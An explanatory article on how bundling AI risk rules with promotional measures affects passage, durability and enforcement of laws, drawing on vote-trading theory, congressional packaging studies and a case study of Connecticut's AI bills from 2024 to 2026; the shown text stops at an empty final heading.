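# Combining AI risk rules with economic promotion: effects on passage, durability and enforcement

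## What it means to combine risk rules and promotion in one AI law

A combined artificial intelligence (AI) law is a single statute that contains both risk rules and promotional measures. Risk rules are legal duties on the people who build or use AI systems, meant to prevent harm. For example, a company may have to audit its software, report serious incidents, or tell applicants that a machine scored them. Promotional measures support the AI economy through grants, tax credits, public computing, training programs or relief from regulation.

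Much of the evidence comes from US states. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 in 2024, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a government-relations firm. States had enacted another 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Counts vary by source, and the center's total for 2025 is 159. Combining a risk rule with promotional measures could help or hurt the rule, and the effect could differ for whether it passes, whether it survives later legislatures, and whether anyone enforces it.

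### Four ways to pair them

A state legislature that wants every vendor of hiring software to pay for an independent audit each year could put that requirement in the same bill as something popular. Title I would require the audit, and Title II would give community colleges $20 million for AI courses. Nothing would connect the two titles once the governor signed the bill. The colleges would keep their money even if no vendor ever filed an audit, and a later legislature could repeal Title I and leave Title II alone. Any effect of this kind of pairing therefore has to come through votes. Legislators call a bill that joins measures from several policy areas for a single vote an omnibus bill. The supporters of each part may be trading votes with one another, which is called a logroll.

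A legislature can also create a dual-mandate agency, which both promotes the AI industry and enforces the risk rules. For example, a new state AI Office might recruit AI companies and also review their audits. The two tasks might even come from separate statutes, but they share a director, a staff and a budget, so an employee who spends a week at a trade fair has a week less to review audits.

A conditional subsidy ties risk rules and promotion together much more tightly. Suppose the state owns a computing cluster and sells time on it at a discount, but only to vendors with a current audit, and a vendor that skips an audit has to repay the discount. The subsidy then helps enforce the audit requirement, but not against vendors that have no use for the cluster. Conditions can also discourage risk rules. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to explore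 withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as Brennen describes, which gives states a financial reason not to have risk rules.

Finally, the legislature can promote AI by offering firms relief from rules. In a regulatory sandbox, a vendor might test a new product on real applicants for twelve months, supervised by state officials, with the audit duty suspended. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, works on a larger scale. Congress might write one national audit duty and cancel every state's version. Neither needs a large budget, so the benefit can reach firms quickly. But both promote AI by removing risk rules, so anyone judging how strict the whole package is has to subtract the relief from the duties.

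Real bills combine these forms. A single bill can include a training fund, a sandbox and a new office, and each can affect the audit duty differently.

### Votes and money

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines veto players as the decision-makers who must agree before the status quo can change. For a federal law in the United States, they are the House, the Senate and the President, although two thirds of both chambers can override the President. In most states, they are the two chambers and the governor. Changing the law gets harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart, because there are fewer alternatives that they all prefer to the present law. A veto player whose preferences lie between those of the others adds no obstacle, so a governor from the party that controls both chambers may hardly matter.

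Adding a promotional measure to a bill can lead a reluctant veto player to prefer the bill to the status quo. A senator who would reject the audit duty alone might accept it together with a new college program back home. Once the bill passes, it becomes the status quo, so anyone who wants to repeal it must get all the same veto players to agree.

*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service (Congress's own research staff), explains that Congress normally authorizes programs and funds them in separate steps. An authorization sets up a program or gives an agency its powers, and an appropriation lets the agency spend money. Congress may fund an authorized program only partly or not at all, even if the authorizing law names a minimum sum. It may also refuse money specifically to stop an agency from enforcing a rule, and the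 agency generally cannot pay for that work with funds meant for something else. The agency's legal duty remains in all these cases, since a mere failure to appropriate enough money does not repeal it, but the agency is unable to carry it out.

Congress can appropriate far less than it authorizes. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) reports that for fiscal 2025 Congress authorized $16.7 billion for the foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, but appropriated $9.06 billion, a little over half. President Trump cancelled $234 million of that, money for large research facilities, after rejecting Congress's designation of it as emergency spending. Three earlier laws, from 2002, 2007 and 2010, also authorized growth that later appropriations failed to match.

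This affects both parts of a combined law. A grant program can't pay out without an appropriation, so the benefit that won a senator's vote may never arrive. The audit duty binds vendors without any appropriation, but someone has to be paid to read the audits. Repealing the duty requires every veto player to agree, but where the reader's salary depends on a new spending bill every year, one chamber's refusal may be enough to end it.

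### What to look for at each stage

Enactment is the easiest of the three outcomes to observe. A bill passes, is vetoed, or dies, usually without a final vote. According to MultiState, roughly 12 percent of state AI bills from 2025 became law, so failure is the normal result and needs no special explanation. Recording which text passed is harder. If a sponsor removes an audit requirement to preserve the bill's college funding, the risk rule has failed even though the bill passed.

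"The political struggle does not end" with enactment, according to the publisher's summary of *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008), and some admired reforms endure while others do not. A later legislature can repeal a risk rule, delay its start, narrow it (fewer companies, fewer duties, more exemptions) or strengthen it. The rule is durable if it is still in force some years later at about its original strictness. A statute can survive in name after its rules have been weakened. Colorado legislators, for example, substantially cut back the scope of their 2024 AI law this year. Promotional measures can be cut back too. Brennen reports that in 2026 Washington State ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment in data centers, and Maine excluded data centers from a tax break on business equipment. So it makes sense to track the two halves of a combined law separately.

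The measures of enforcement are staff, budget, available penalties and cases opened. An enacted risk rule is hollow if it lacks the duties, money, staff, penalties or will needed to change anyone's behavior. Case counts are misleading on their own, because zero cases could mean that every vendor complies. But zero cases at an office with no investigators is fairly strong evidence that the rule is hollow.

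It is tempting to treat "durable" and "hollow" as opposites. They are answers to separate questions, as the invented audit duty shows:

| | Officials enforce the duty | Nobody enforces the duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Still in force, about as strict, years later** | Vendors file audits, and the AI Office fines those that do not | The duty stays in the state code, but the AI Office has no one to read an audit |
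| **Repealed or weakened early** | The first large fines send vendors to the capitol, and the next legislature repeals the duty | Legislators postpone the start date twice, then repeal the duty before it begins |

The rule in the top right corner is durable but unenforced. The rule in the bottom left is enforced but not durable, and it may have done more good in two years than the other did in ten. Durability and enforcement could even conflict, because enforcement gives companies a reason to seek repeal, while a duty that burdens nobody can remain law unchallenged.

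### The hopeful case and the suspicious one

The hopeful argument for combined laws is that benefits bring in votes the risk rule could not win alone, and that the people who receive those benefits then organize to protect them, which gives the law new defenders after it passes. Political scientists call this second process policy feedback, in which a law creates groups that later defend or attack it.

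The second step is weak, at least for the side-by-side form. Community colleges will defend their $20 million, but they would have little reason to defend an audit of hiring software unless they thought that losing one title would mean losing the other. A conditional subsidy looks more promising, because vendors that have already paid for audits to get cheap computing may want their competitors to have to pay for them too.

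On the suspicious view, bargaining weakens the duties before the bill passes, and afterwards promotion takes the money and attention that enforcement needed. The idea behind this view comes from the American political scientist Murray Edelman. His article *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) set out to explain why large groups with a stake in business regulation so often stay quiet about it. It separates two things that people can want from government: resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, and a symbol that somebody has dealt with a threat. A statute can provide the symbol without much of the resources, and the people it reassures stop pressing for action.

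For combined laws, the most important part of the argument is the contrast between small organized groups, which have precise information and pursue specific benefits, and large unorganized groups, which respond to reassurance. The contrast also appears in a chapter of the same title in Edelman's 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*. In the history of a regulatory statute, according to a passage that Econlib's *a must read* (2010) reproduces, "the provisions least significant for resource allocation are most widely publicized." Once the public is reassured, organized groups can claim more than they could have got without the statute. In the invented bill, the audit would get the publicity while the industry got the computing cluster.

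This can happen even when a law's sponsor is sincere. Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, held that the most powerful political symbols come from people who believe in them. He expected the effect when the public is anxious and a policy's results are hard to judge. People in a poor neighborhood know whether they got the traffic light they asked for, and a farm corporation knows exactly what its subsidy is worth, but consumers can rarely tell which price ceiling protects them. Laws against pollution brought a sense of victory although it was "usually far from clear" that they came with the money or the will for enforcement. Edelman used the same reasoning to explain why weak regulators survive criticism, since politicians still win votes by supporting them. If he is right, some rules will last because they are hollow. AI audits fit his conditions well, since hardly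 any voter could say whether an audit had made a hiring program safer.

Still, Edelman was generalizing from studies of American antitrust law, utility commissions and the like, and did not claim that all regulation is symbolic. Companies often spend heavily to defeat risk rules, which suggests they expect the rules to have some effect. In a combined law, the suspicion that the risk rules are symbolic can be tested fairly directly by checking whether the legislature funded the promotional half but not the enforcement staff.

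### Why the record is hard to read

Comparing combined bills with bills that contain only risk rules could mislead, because sponsors decide which bills to combine. They have most reason to add economic promotion when a bill is already at risk of failing.

Comparing the pass rates of plain and combined bills can be misleading, as a hypothetical set of 200 audit bills shows. Half have solid support and a 50 percent chance of passing. The other half have weak support and a 5 percent chance. Sponsors leave the first group alone and add a training fund to every bill in the second, which raises its chance to 15 percent. On average, 50 of the 100 plain bills and 15 of the 100 combined bills will pass. A reader comparing those totals would conclude that adding money lowers a bill's chances, even though it tripled the chances of every bill that received it.

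Combining the two can also appear to help passage more than it does. If a popular governor wants to sign a big AI law and puts everything into one bill, the bill may pass because of the governor's support, but observers will credit the training fund.

The second problem is worse. Sponsors who add money to a struggling bill usually also weaken its duties in the same week, often in the same amendment. Suppose each of the struggling bills gained its training fund and lost half of the vendors it covered, and ten more bills passed than would have otherwise. We couldn't tell from the final votes whether the money, the smaller audit duty, or both made the difference, because legislators voted only on the two changes together.

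The same problem affects comparisons of durability, which can include only laws that passed and so lean toward rules that were acceptable enough to pass. If bargaining had already removed whatever companies objected to, a law's lasting for years unchallenged is little evidence that its grants protected it. Broader trends also make the effect of combining hard to isolate. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from an advocacy group for startups, reports that broad AI frameworks lost ground across the states that year to narrower rules on particular products and uses, so a combined bill that shrank in 2026 might have shrunk even without the promotion measures.

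Brennen checked whether the threat to broadband money had kept states from passing AI laws. States that had enacted one by July 1 had an average of $742.2 million in broadband funding, against $920.9 million for those that had not, as one would expect if the threat worked. But the groups are small enough that moving California alone into the first one reverses the comparison, to $873.7 million against $779.6 million.

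A single bill that is reintroduced over several sessions can be more informative than a comparison of fifty states. If the sponsor adds the grants one year and cuts the duties the next, and the same veto players respond each time, researchers can see which change affected their positions.

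## How packaging wins and loses votes

Majority voting gives a legislator who strongly opposes a bill the same weight as one who mildly favors it. The economists Buchanan and Tullock, in the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), treat this as a serious defect that logrolling, or vote trading, can repair. A legislator who cares a lot about roads and little about schools can vote a colleague's way on schools in return for the colleague's vote on roads, and both gain. Legislators can make such trades openly, bill by bill, but in most combined laws the trade is implicit, because someone has put several policies to a single vote.

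Their main example is a township of 100 farmers who vote on repairs to local roads and share the cost through a property tax. Only four or five farmers depend on any one road. If the farmers vote on each road separately, every repair fails, because about 95 of them would be paying for a road they never use. If they trade votes, each group can find enough partners for a majority, and the township repairs its roads. But the 51 farmers in a deal pay only about half the cost, since the tax also falls on the other 49, so they approve repairs that aren't worth the full price. Any majority of 51 is also unstable, because the excluded farmers can form a new one by promising two of its members excellent roads.

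Money for community colleges fits this model well, because a few districts get the benefit and all taxpayers share the cost. An audit duty instead puts the cost on a few vendors and spreads the benefit across many job applicants. This matters because vote trading helps whoever cares most. Buchanan and Tullock point out that it changes a result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, and that even a small amount of trading will defeat a measure with 51 percent support if little of that support is intense. So if most legislators mildly favor AI audits and a few strongly oppose them, logrolling threatens the audits, because opponents can offer favors on other bills in exchange for votes. A sponsor who adds college money to the audit bill is also trading benefits for votes, but to get the audits passed.

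### Three legislators and two measures

Suppose a legislature has three members, A, B and C, and is considering a safety rule and a training fund. The numbers below are each member's gain or loss compared with having no law, which is worth 0 to everyone.

| | A | B | C | Vote against no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule alone | 4 | −1 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| Training fund alone | −1 | 3 | −1 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
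| Both in one package | 3 | 2 | −2 | Passes, 2 to 1 |

The package works because A and B each accept a loss of 1 to get something they value much more. Without the fund, A's rule has no chance of passing. This trade is the whole case for combining the two measures, and it is a good but limited one.

But the package wins only against having no law. B and C both prefer the fund alone to the package, because it is worth 3 to B instead of 2 and costs C 1 instead of 2. A and C both prefer the rule alone to the package. A and C also prefer no law to the fund alone. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle: the package beats no law, no law beats the fund alone, and the fund alone beats the package.

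This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a measure would fail by itself, the majority that opposes it would also prefer to remove it from any package. The argument assumes only that a legislator's opinion of one part doesn't depend on whether the other part passes. Under that assumption, as Casella and Macé (2020) explain in their review of the theory in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, the only outcome that could beat all the others is the one majorities would choose by voting on each measure separately. Here that outcome is no law, which loses to the package. A conditional subsidy might avoid the problem. If only audited vendors could use the training fund, removing the audit would change the fund's value to B.

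Theorists have disagreed about how far this generalizes. Koehler, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, set out to prove that vote trading and circular majorities require the same preferences. Casella and Macé conclude that endless trading and circular majorities are not logically connected if traders make binding deals and look only one step ahead. But circular majorities are unavoidable for a package of two measures that would each fail alone.

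It follows that whoever controls the agenda can choose the result. If members simply vote for whichever option they prefer each time, the order of two votes is enough to produce any of the four outcomes:

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alone or no law? No law wins | No law or package? | Package |
| Package or fund alone? Fund wins | Fund alone or no law? | No law |
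| Package or no law? Package wins | Package or fund alone? | Fund alone |
| Package or no law? Package wins | Package or rule alone? | Rule alone |

Within a single session, legislatures usually vote last on whether to pass the bill or have no law, so the contest is over amendments. The package passes if the chair allows only a yes-or-no vote. But if the chair first allows a motion to strike the safety rule, the result may well be no law, because the fund will fail on its own. B should anticipate this and vote to keep the rule, however much B dislikes it, since that vote can save the package.

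That works only while the fund would fail alone. If it could pass by another route, such as the state budget, B has no reason to protect the rule. Connecticut's 2025 session ended roughly this way, with some promotional measures enacted and the main risk rules left out. B's incentive also changes after the law passes, because once the colleges have spent the money, B has little to lose by joining C to repeal the rule.

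The chair also controls what goes into the package. A is 3 better off with the package than with no law, and B is 2 better off, so the chair could add an exemption for the largest vendors that leaves A and B each 1 worse off and still win by 2 to 1. Casella and Macé describe this as a standard power of anyone who assembles bundles, since an extra item that voters dislike can pass if it is small enough compared with the rest. A risk rule could therefore start out strong and end up with almost no force, even though a majority never wanted the exemption.

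### Trades that leave everyone worse off

Under the package in the example, A and B each gain 5 and C loses 2, so it does more good than harm overall. The vote doesn't guarantee this, because A and B would pass the package just as readily if C lost 20.

Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed what can happen when such costs to outsiders accumulate. Their example has three voters and six proposals. Without any trading, each proposal passes by 2 to 1 and each voter ends up with a total gain of 2. Then voters 2 and 3 make a deal. Voter 2 mildly likes a proposal (worth 2) that voter 3 hates (worth −4), and voter 3 mildly likes another that voter 2 hates, by the same amounts. They swap votes and both proposals fail. Each of them gives up 2 and avoids a loss of 4. But voter 1 liked both proposals, at 3 each, and loses 6. The other two pairs then make deals of the same kind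 on the remaining four proposals:

| Total gain after each trade | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade leaves the two voters who make it better off by 2 each and the outsider worse off by 6. After three trades, each voter has gained 4 from their own trades and lost 6 from the trade between the other two. Refusing to take part wouldn't have helped voter 1, who was already at −4 before making any trade and would have stayed there.

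Riker and Brams thought that occasional vote trades probably do good and that the danger comes when everybody trades all the time. Later work by Casella and Macé is slightly more optimistic. They found that if groups of any size can make deals, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result that no alternative would improve for everyone. The three voters could, for instance, agree to cancel all their deals. But the theorem guarantees only that such a sequence exists, and legislators may not follow it.

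In a model by the economists Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia, which Casella and Macé discuss, a chair can produce the same kind of loss on purpose. Their example has three projects, each worth 3 to one voter and −2 to the other two. Each project would fail on its own, and all three together would fail unanimously because each voter would lose 1. The chair instead cuts every project in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Each bill gives two voters a gain of 0.5 and passes by 2 to 1. Together, the three bills enact all three projects in full, which the voters would have rejected unanimously as a single package.

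One combined AI law in a session of ordinary bills looks like an occasional trade, and these results give no strong reason to object to it. A legislature that passes most of its business in packages is closer to the conditions that produce the paradox. The results do undermine the common inference that if a majority voted for a package, most legislators wanted the risk rule in it or are better off with it.

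### Which bills leaders attach to larger ones

In *Hitching a Ride*, Krutz (2001) studied how packaging worked in the US Congress. He defined an omnibus bill as a major bill that was unusually long and covered at least three broad policy areas or ten narrower ones. Congress enacted 98 percent of the 242 omnibus bills he found between 1949 and 1994, so he examined which smaller bills got into them rather than which omnibus bills passed.

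In 1982, for example, supporters of an expired airport program faced nine congressional committees and an argument over the program's direction. Senate leaders attached the program to a popular tax bill. The chair of the House aviation subcommittee, who welcomed the move, said members would otherwise have offered "contentious amendments." Such amendments correspond to the motions to strike that break up a package in the three-legislator example.

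Krutz collected 3,190 bills from 1979 to 1994 that Congress had seriously considered, judging by their coverage in the annual *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*. Leaders had attached 511 of them, or 16 percent, to omnibus bills. He used a logit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each feature of a bill affected its chance of being attached when the other features stayed the same.

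| Feature of the bill | Change in probability of attachment |
|---|---|
| Opposition in Congress | +.30 |
| Opposition from the president | +.39 |
| Distributive content, such as projects for particular districts | +.23 |
| Subject split among more committees than average (by one standard deviation) | +.36 |
| More prominent than average (by one standard deviation) | −.44 |

Krutz gives these as maximum changes, measured from a base probability of .5, where the logit curve is steepest. Opposition in Congress, for example, would raise a bill's chance of attachment from .5 to .80. The changes would be smaller for a bill that started at the sample's average of .16. By the same estimates, congressional opposition would raise its chance to about .43, and greater prominence would lower it to about .01.

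About 98 percent of the bills that leaders attached to omnibus bills became law, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Packaging can't explain the whole gap, because leaders also preferred bills from their own party and its agenda. But opposition to a bill also made them more likely to attach it, which suggests that they were using omnibus bills to rescue measures in trouble.

Krutz attributes the prominence result to leaders' fear of retaliation. Members want to take part in big decisions, and presidents want to be able to veto them separately, so a leader who puts a famous measure in a package risks losing the package or the leadership position. This explanation suggests that an obscure duty to report AI incidents could be added to a larger bill much more easily than a well-known rule for frontier developers (the companies that train the largest general-purpose models). Publicity may persuade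 legislators both to act on AI safety and to debate it separately. An added measure also benefits from being overshadowed by something bigger, but the risk rule is often the best-known part of a combined AI bill.

I would be wrong to read the −.44 as a precise penalty, however.

It is the least certain of the five estimates. It also depends on the length of the *Almanac*'s coverage, and a bill that leaders added to an omnibus early in the year may have received less coverage for that reason.

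### Newer evidence from spending bills

Most omnibus bills since the mid-1970s have involved the budget, and Congress now usually passes its annual spending bills in packages. Reynolds and Hanson (2023), in *Just How Unorthodox?*, identified 235 non-spending measures that Congress had added to such packages between 2007 and 2016. They also interviewed ten people, mostly congressional staff, who had worked on these deals. They could not repeat Krutz's regression, because nobody keeps a list of the measures that leaders considered and turned down. Their evidence shows how add-ons get in, but not how much any feature improves a measure's chances.

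Krutz found that opposition made a bill more likely to be attached to a package, while the staff interviewed said that leaders avoided anything controversial enough to lose the package votes. One former Senate aide said that the add-ons were almost always "additive to the vote totals." These findings can both hold if the effect of opposition depends on who is opposed. A handful of senators were blocking routine bills on public lands, for example, and a spending package was a way around them. Leaders would have reason to leave out a bill if its opponents were people whose votes the package needed.

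Those people include committee members. According to Reynolds and Hanson, leaders rarely include a measure unless the committee responsible for the subject has cleared it. Any of the "Four Corners," the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber, can also block an item by refusing to agree to it. So an AI risk rule that joins a spending package to avoid a hostile floor vote may instead be blocked in private by a hostile committee chair, whom its supporters have less chance to embarrass publicly.

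In the same interviews, a House committee aide described starting negotiations with one "must have" for each of the four corners, often a partisan measure that the others disliked, and then adding smaller items that most of them could accept. A risk rule could enter a package this way as one side's "must have", with a promotional measure or preemption as the other's. However, the add-ons attracted slightly less bipartisan sponsorship than public laws overall, averaging about 0.32 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 (all cosponsors from one party) to 1 (an even split).

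The evidence is mixed on whether packaging weakens presidents. When Krutz compared 87 omnibus bills with 263 other major bills, he judged that the president had dominated 9 percent of the omnibus bills and 26 percent of the others. That makes sense, because a president who vetoes a package also loses the provisions they want. But *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (Hassell and Kernell, 2016) examined hundreds of policy provisions attached to spending bills from 1985 to 2008 and found that veto threats brought the final laws closer to what the president wanted. A president may therefore have plenty of influence while Congress is writing a package, even with little choice once it is finished.

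### Why AI packages are different

All this evidence comes from bills that Congress badly needed to pass. If a spending package fails, parts of the government shut down, so members will accept many provisions they dislike. No agency closes if Congress fails to pass the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal package. When a combined AI bill fails, the law usually stays as it is, which is what opponents of the risk rule want. Supporters of the rule have to attract votes with the bill's economic measures, such as a training fund or a computing cluster. The 98 percent success rate of the omnibus bills Krutz studied is therefore a poor guide to how a free-standing AI package will do.

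Unlike Congress, some state legislatures must also limit each law to one subject. Minnesota's constitution has such a rule, mainly to prevent logrolling. A bill whose parts all concern AI is more likely to meet that test than one that combines AI audits with highway money, but the rule still limits what a sponsor can offer. Most governors can also veto individual spending items, so a governor could strike the training fund and sign the rest, leaving B with the safety rule and nothing in return. If B expects this, the deal may never happen.

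A sweetener helps only if it benefits the veto player who objects. Suppose A and B have agreed on their package, but a governor also has to sign it. The governor values the safety rule at −3 and the training fund at 1, so the package is worth −2 and the governor vetoes it. Doubling the money for B's district doesn't help, because B was already voting yes. The sponsors need to add something worth more than 2 to the governor.

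Even that may be too little if the governor can get the training fund through the state budget. Not signing is then worth 1 to the governor instead of 0, so the sponsors have to offer something worth more than 3. A benefit the objector can get elsewhere has almost no bargaining value. This is especially a problem for training programs and small grants, which are popular and easy to fund separately.

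It also matters why the governor objects. A governor who worries that the state lacks skilled workers might accept a training fund as a fair exchange. If the worry is that AI companies will leave, community college courses don't address it, and the companies would much rather have fewer duties. Offering them a regulatory sandbox or more exemptions may well win the signature, but the sponsors would be giving up parts of the rule to get it.

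## Connecticut: one bill over three sessions

State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, sponsored a broad AI bill in the Connecticut Senate in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Senate passed all three, but only the last became law. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, held office throughout and was the most important of those who could block the bills. Because the sponsor and governor stayed the same while the contents changed each year, the bills come unusually close to a repeated experiment. But there are only three cases, and public concern about AI was changing over the same period.

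| | 2024 (SB 2) | 2025 (SB 2, as the Senate passed it) | 2026 (SB 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk rules | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI; reporting duties; deepfake penalties | Disclosure, explanation and appeal for important automated decisions; a crime of sharing fake intimate images | Notices about AI in employment; chatbot safety; whistleblower protection; limits on minors' social media |
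| Main promotional measures | AI academy, certificates, computing cluster, symposium | AI academy, sandbox plan, talent programs, plan for an AI safety institute | AI academy, sandbox plan, talent programs |
| Senate vote | 24–12 | 32–4 | 32–4 |
| House vote | None | None | 131–17 |
| Governor | Threatened a veto | Threatened a veto | Signed |

Maroney had already passed one AI law in 2023, which made state government disclose its use of AI. It "sailed through" both chambers and Lamont signed it, according to the news site CT Mirror. The difficulties began when Maroney proposed duties for private companies.

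### 2024: benefits that won no Republican votes

The 2024 bill was about algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex or another protected trait. It would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from such discrimination starting in July 2025. *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), by the state business association CBIA, found reporting requirements for "high-risk" AI across the bill's first eight sections. High-risk AI was essentially any system that made or controlled an important decision about a person.

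The bill also included substantial measures for economic promotion. *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page in LegiScan's database of state bills, lists a "Citizens AI Academy", college certificates, AI content in workforce training, a computing cluster and a showcase called the CT AI Symposium.

None of this won over any Republican senators, and the Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 on party lines. CT Mirror reported that Lamont considered the bill premature and potentially bad for the state's technology sector, and thought regulation was better left to Congress or a group of states. The academy did not address any of these objections. House Speaker Matt Ritter had told Maroney that a House vote was unlikely unless he dealt with the administration's concerns about the first seven sections, which were in the part of the bill that imposed the duties. Maroney narrowed those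 sections, but not enough, and Ritter never called the vote.

Companies were less united against the bill than the governor's worry about business might suggest. Microsoft and IBM supported it, and Google had moved from opposed to neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members are mostly small and mid-sized firms, opposed it.

### 2025: the training money passes without the rules

Maroney tried again in 2025 with a bill that still required reasonable care, now from developers, deployers (companies that use AI) and "integrators" in between, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025). He scaled it back twice on May 14, the day of the Senate vote. That morning, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*, he announced that companies following a recognized framework for responsible AI would be safe from punitive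 damages, so the bill would encourage precautions instead of mandating them. By that night he had removed the discrimination sections.

The remaining duties were fairly broad. A company using AI to help decide whether someone got a job, a loan, a home or a college place would have had to tell that person beforehand. If the decision went against them, the company would have had to give them its main reasons, a chance to correct their data and, if the data had been wrong, an appeal. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the same amendment also removed promotional measures, including the computing cluster, the symposium and a technology transfer program. It kept the academy and a plan for a regulatory sandbox, and added AI literacy programs for schools.

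The amended bill passed 32 to 4, with seven of the eleven Republicans in favor. The 2024 bill had also included the academy but won no Republican votes, so the smaller duties are a much better explanation for the new support. Senator Paul Cicarella, the senior Republican on Maroney's committee, gave roughly that reason, saying the revision kept significant consumer protections while limiting developers' and users' exposure to lawsuits (CT Mirror, 2025). Senator Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted yes but said the bill now had "a glaring hole in it". Maroney told Pluribus News that he regretted not having built a coalition big enough "to get the important parts of the bill passed."

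Those concessions won over the Senate Republicans but not Lamont. On the day of the vote he was still worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" across the states, with Connecticut stricter than most. Dan O'Keefe, his chief innovation officer, had argued that it was too early to regulate and that a state with 1 percent of the US population should not be among the first few to do it. The day after the vote, Lamont described the changes as constructive, but he then threatened a veto, and for the second year Ritter did not call the bill for a vote. BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action after the bill was placed on the House calendar on May 16.

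The budget then enacted some of the bill's promotional content. According to CT Mirror, it authorized $500,000 for an academy teaching AI online and $100,000 for training at Boys and Girls Clubs, a quarter of it for the club in Milford, Maroney's home town. It also made sharing synthetic intimate images a crime. In May, the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) had listed three aims for SB 2: transparency and accountability, workforce training, and a ban on those images. The budget included the workforce training and the ban, but not transparency and accountability.

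This split was only partial. A separate privacy law, SB 1295, gave consumers some rights over automated decisions, including the right to question them and to opt out of having their personal data used in important ones. Some of the promotion also failed. Lamont's own bill, SB 1249, included an investment fund and a sandbox, and CBIA saw it as a chance to encourage growth and responsible use of AI, according to its *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills*. The bill left committee in March and went no further than a referral on April 3, according to LegiPlex's bill record, *An Act Addressing Innovations In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). So a promotional bill can stall even when it has the governor's support and imposes no heavy duties.

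Still, Lamont got the academy passed in the budget without accepting any of Maroney's disclosure rules. Legislator B could do the same in the earlier three-member example once the fund had another way to pass.

### 2026: merging bills with the governor

Maroney began the 2026 session at a press conference with Attorney General William Tong, and focused his bill on particular uses of AI more than on everyone who used it. Shortly before the Senate vote on April 21, he replaced the whole text with an amendment that expanded the bill by adding parts of several others. According to CT Mirror (2026), these included a labor committee's proposal on automated employment decisions and two bills that Lamont supported: SB 86, which included a sandbox, and HB 5037, on chatbots and young people's use of social media.

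The result was effectively an omnibus bill. Senator Rob Sampson, a Republican, complained that it was the third or fourth complete rewrite in about 24 hours. Maroney said the bills were combined because there were many AI bills and little time left. That may well be true, as legislators also package bills to save time on the floor. But CT Mirror's reporters thought the latest additions seemed aimed at Lamont, and he and Maroney had a deal by the House vote on May 1. The reporters took the merger as a sign that the governor was willing to let his own proposals pass or fail with Maroney's.

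The Senate passed the bill 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17. Several House Republicans said the new text had dealt with many of their worries about small businesses. Others were unconvinced, and Representative Bill Buckbee said the attempt to protect children online felt "more like theater".

### What Lamont signed

The final text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), became Public Act 26-15. Its 39 sections include these duties:

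- Operators of AI companions, chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, must detect signs of suicide risk and refer the user to help. They must also take measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with minors.
- Employers must tell workers and applicants when AI will be a substantial factor in a decision about them, and what data it will use.
- Frontier developers, here companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, may not punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks. Those with revenue above $500 million also need an anonymous reporting channel. The act asks them for no safety plan and no incident reports to the state.
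- Social media companies need a parent's consent before showing minors feeds based on their personal data.

The governor signed the bill on May 27, 2026, according to the approval note on the act itself. *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the date as May 29. The governor's announcement, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026), is dated June 2.

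Law firms also disagree about whether companies have to assess risks. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments and governance programs among companies' obligations, while Marmor and colleagues write that the employment rules require neither. Marmor and colleagues are right about the employment rules, and no other section of the act requires a private company to carry out a general risk assessment either. Section 38 requires an "impact assessment" only from state agencies that buy AI.

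Both alerts seem in places to describe versions that did not pass. Faegre Drinker discusses a definition of algorithmic discrimination that exempts bias testing and efforts to widen the applicant pool. The act has no such definition, but the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024) did. Marmor and colleagues describe a "safe harbor" program for companies that follow approved guidelines, which the final Senate amendment removed, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). If specialist lawyers could lose track of which version passed, Sampson's complaint about the rewrites was reasonable.

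### Why the third bill passed

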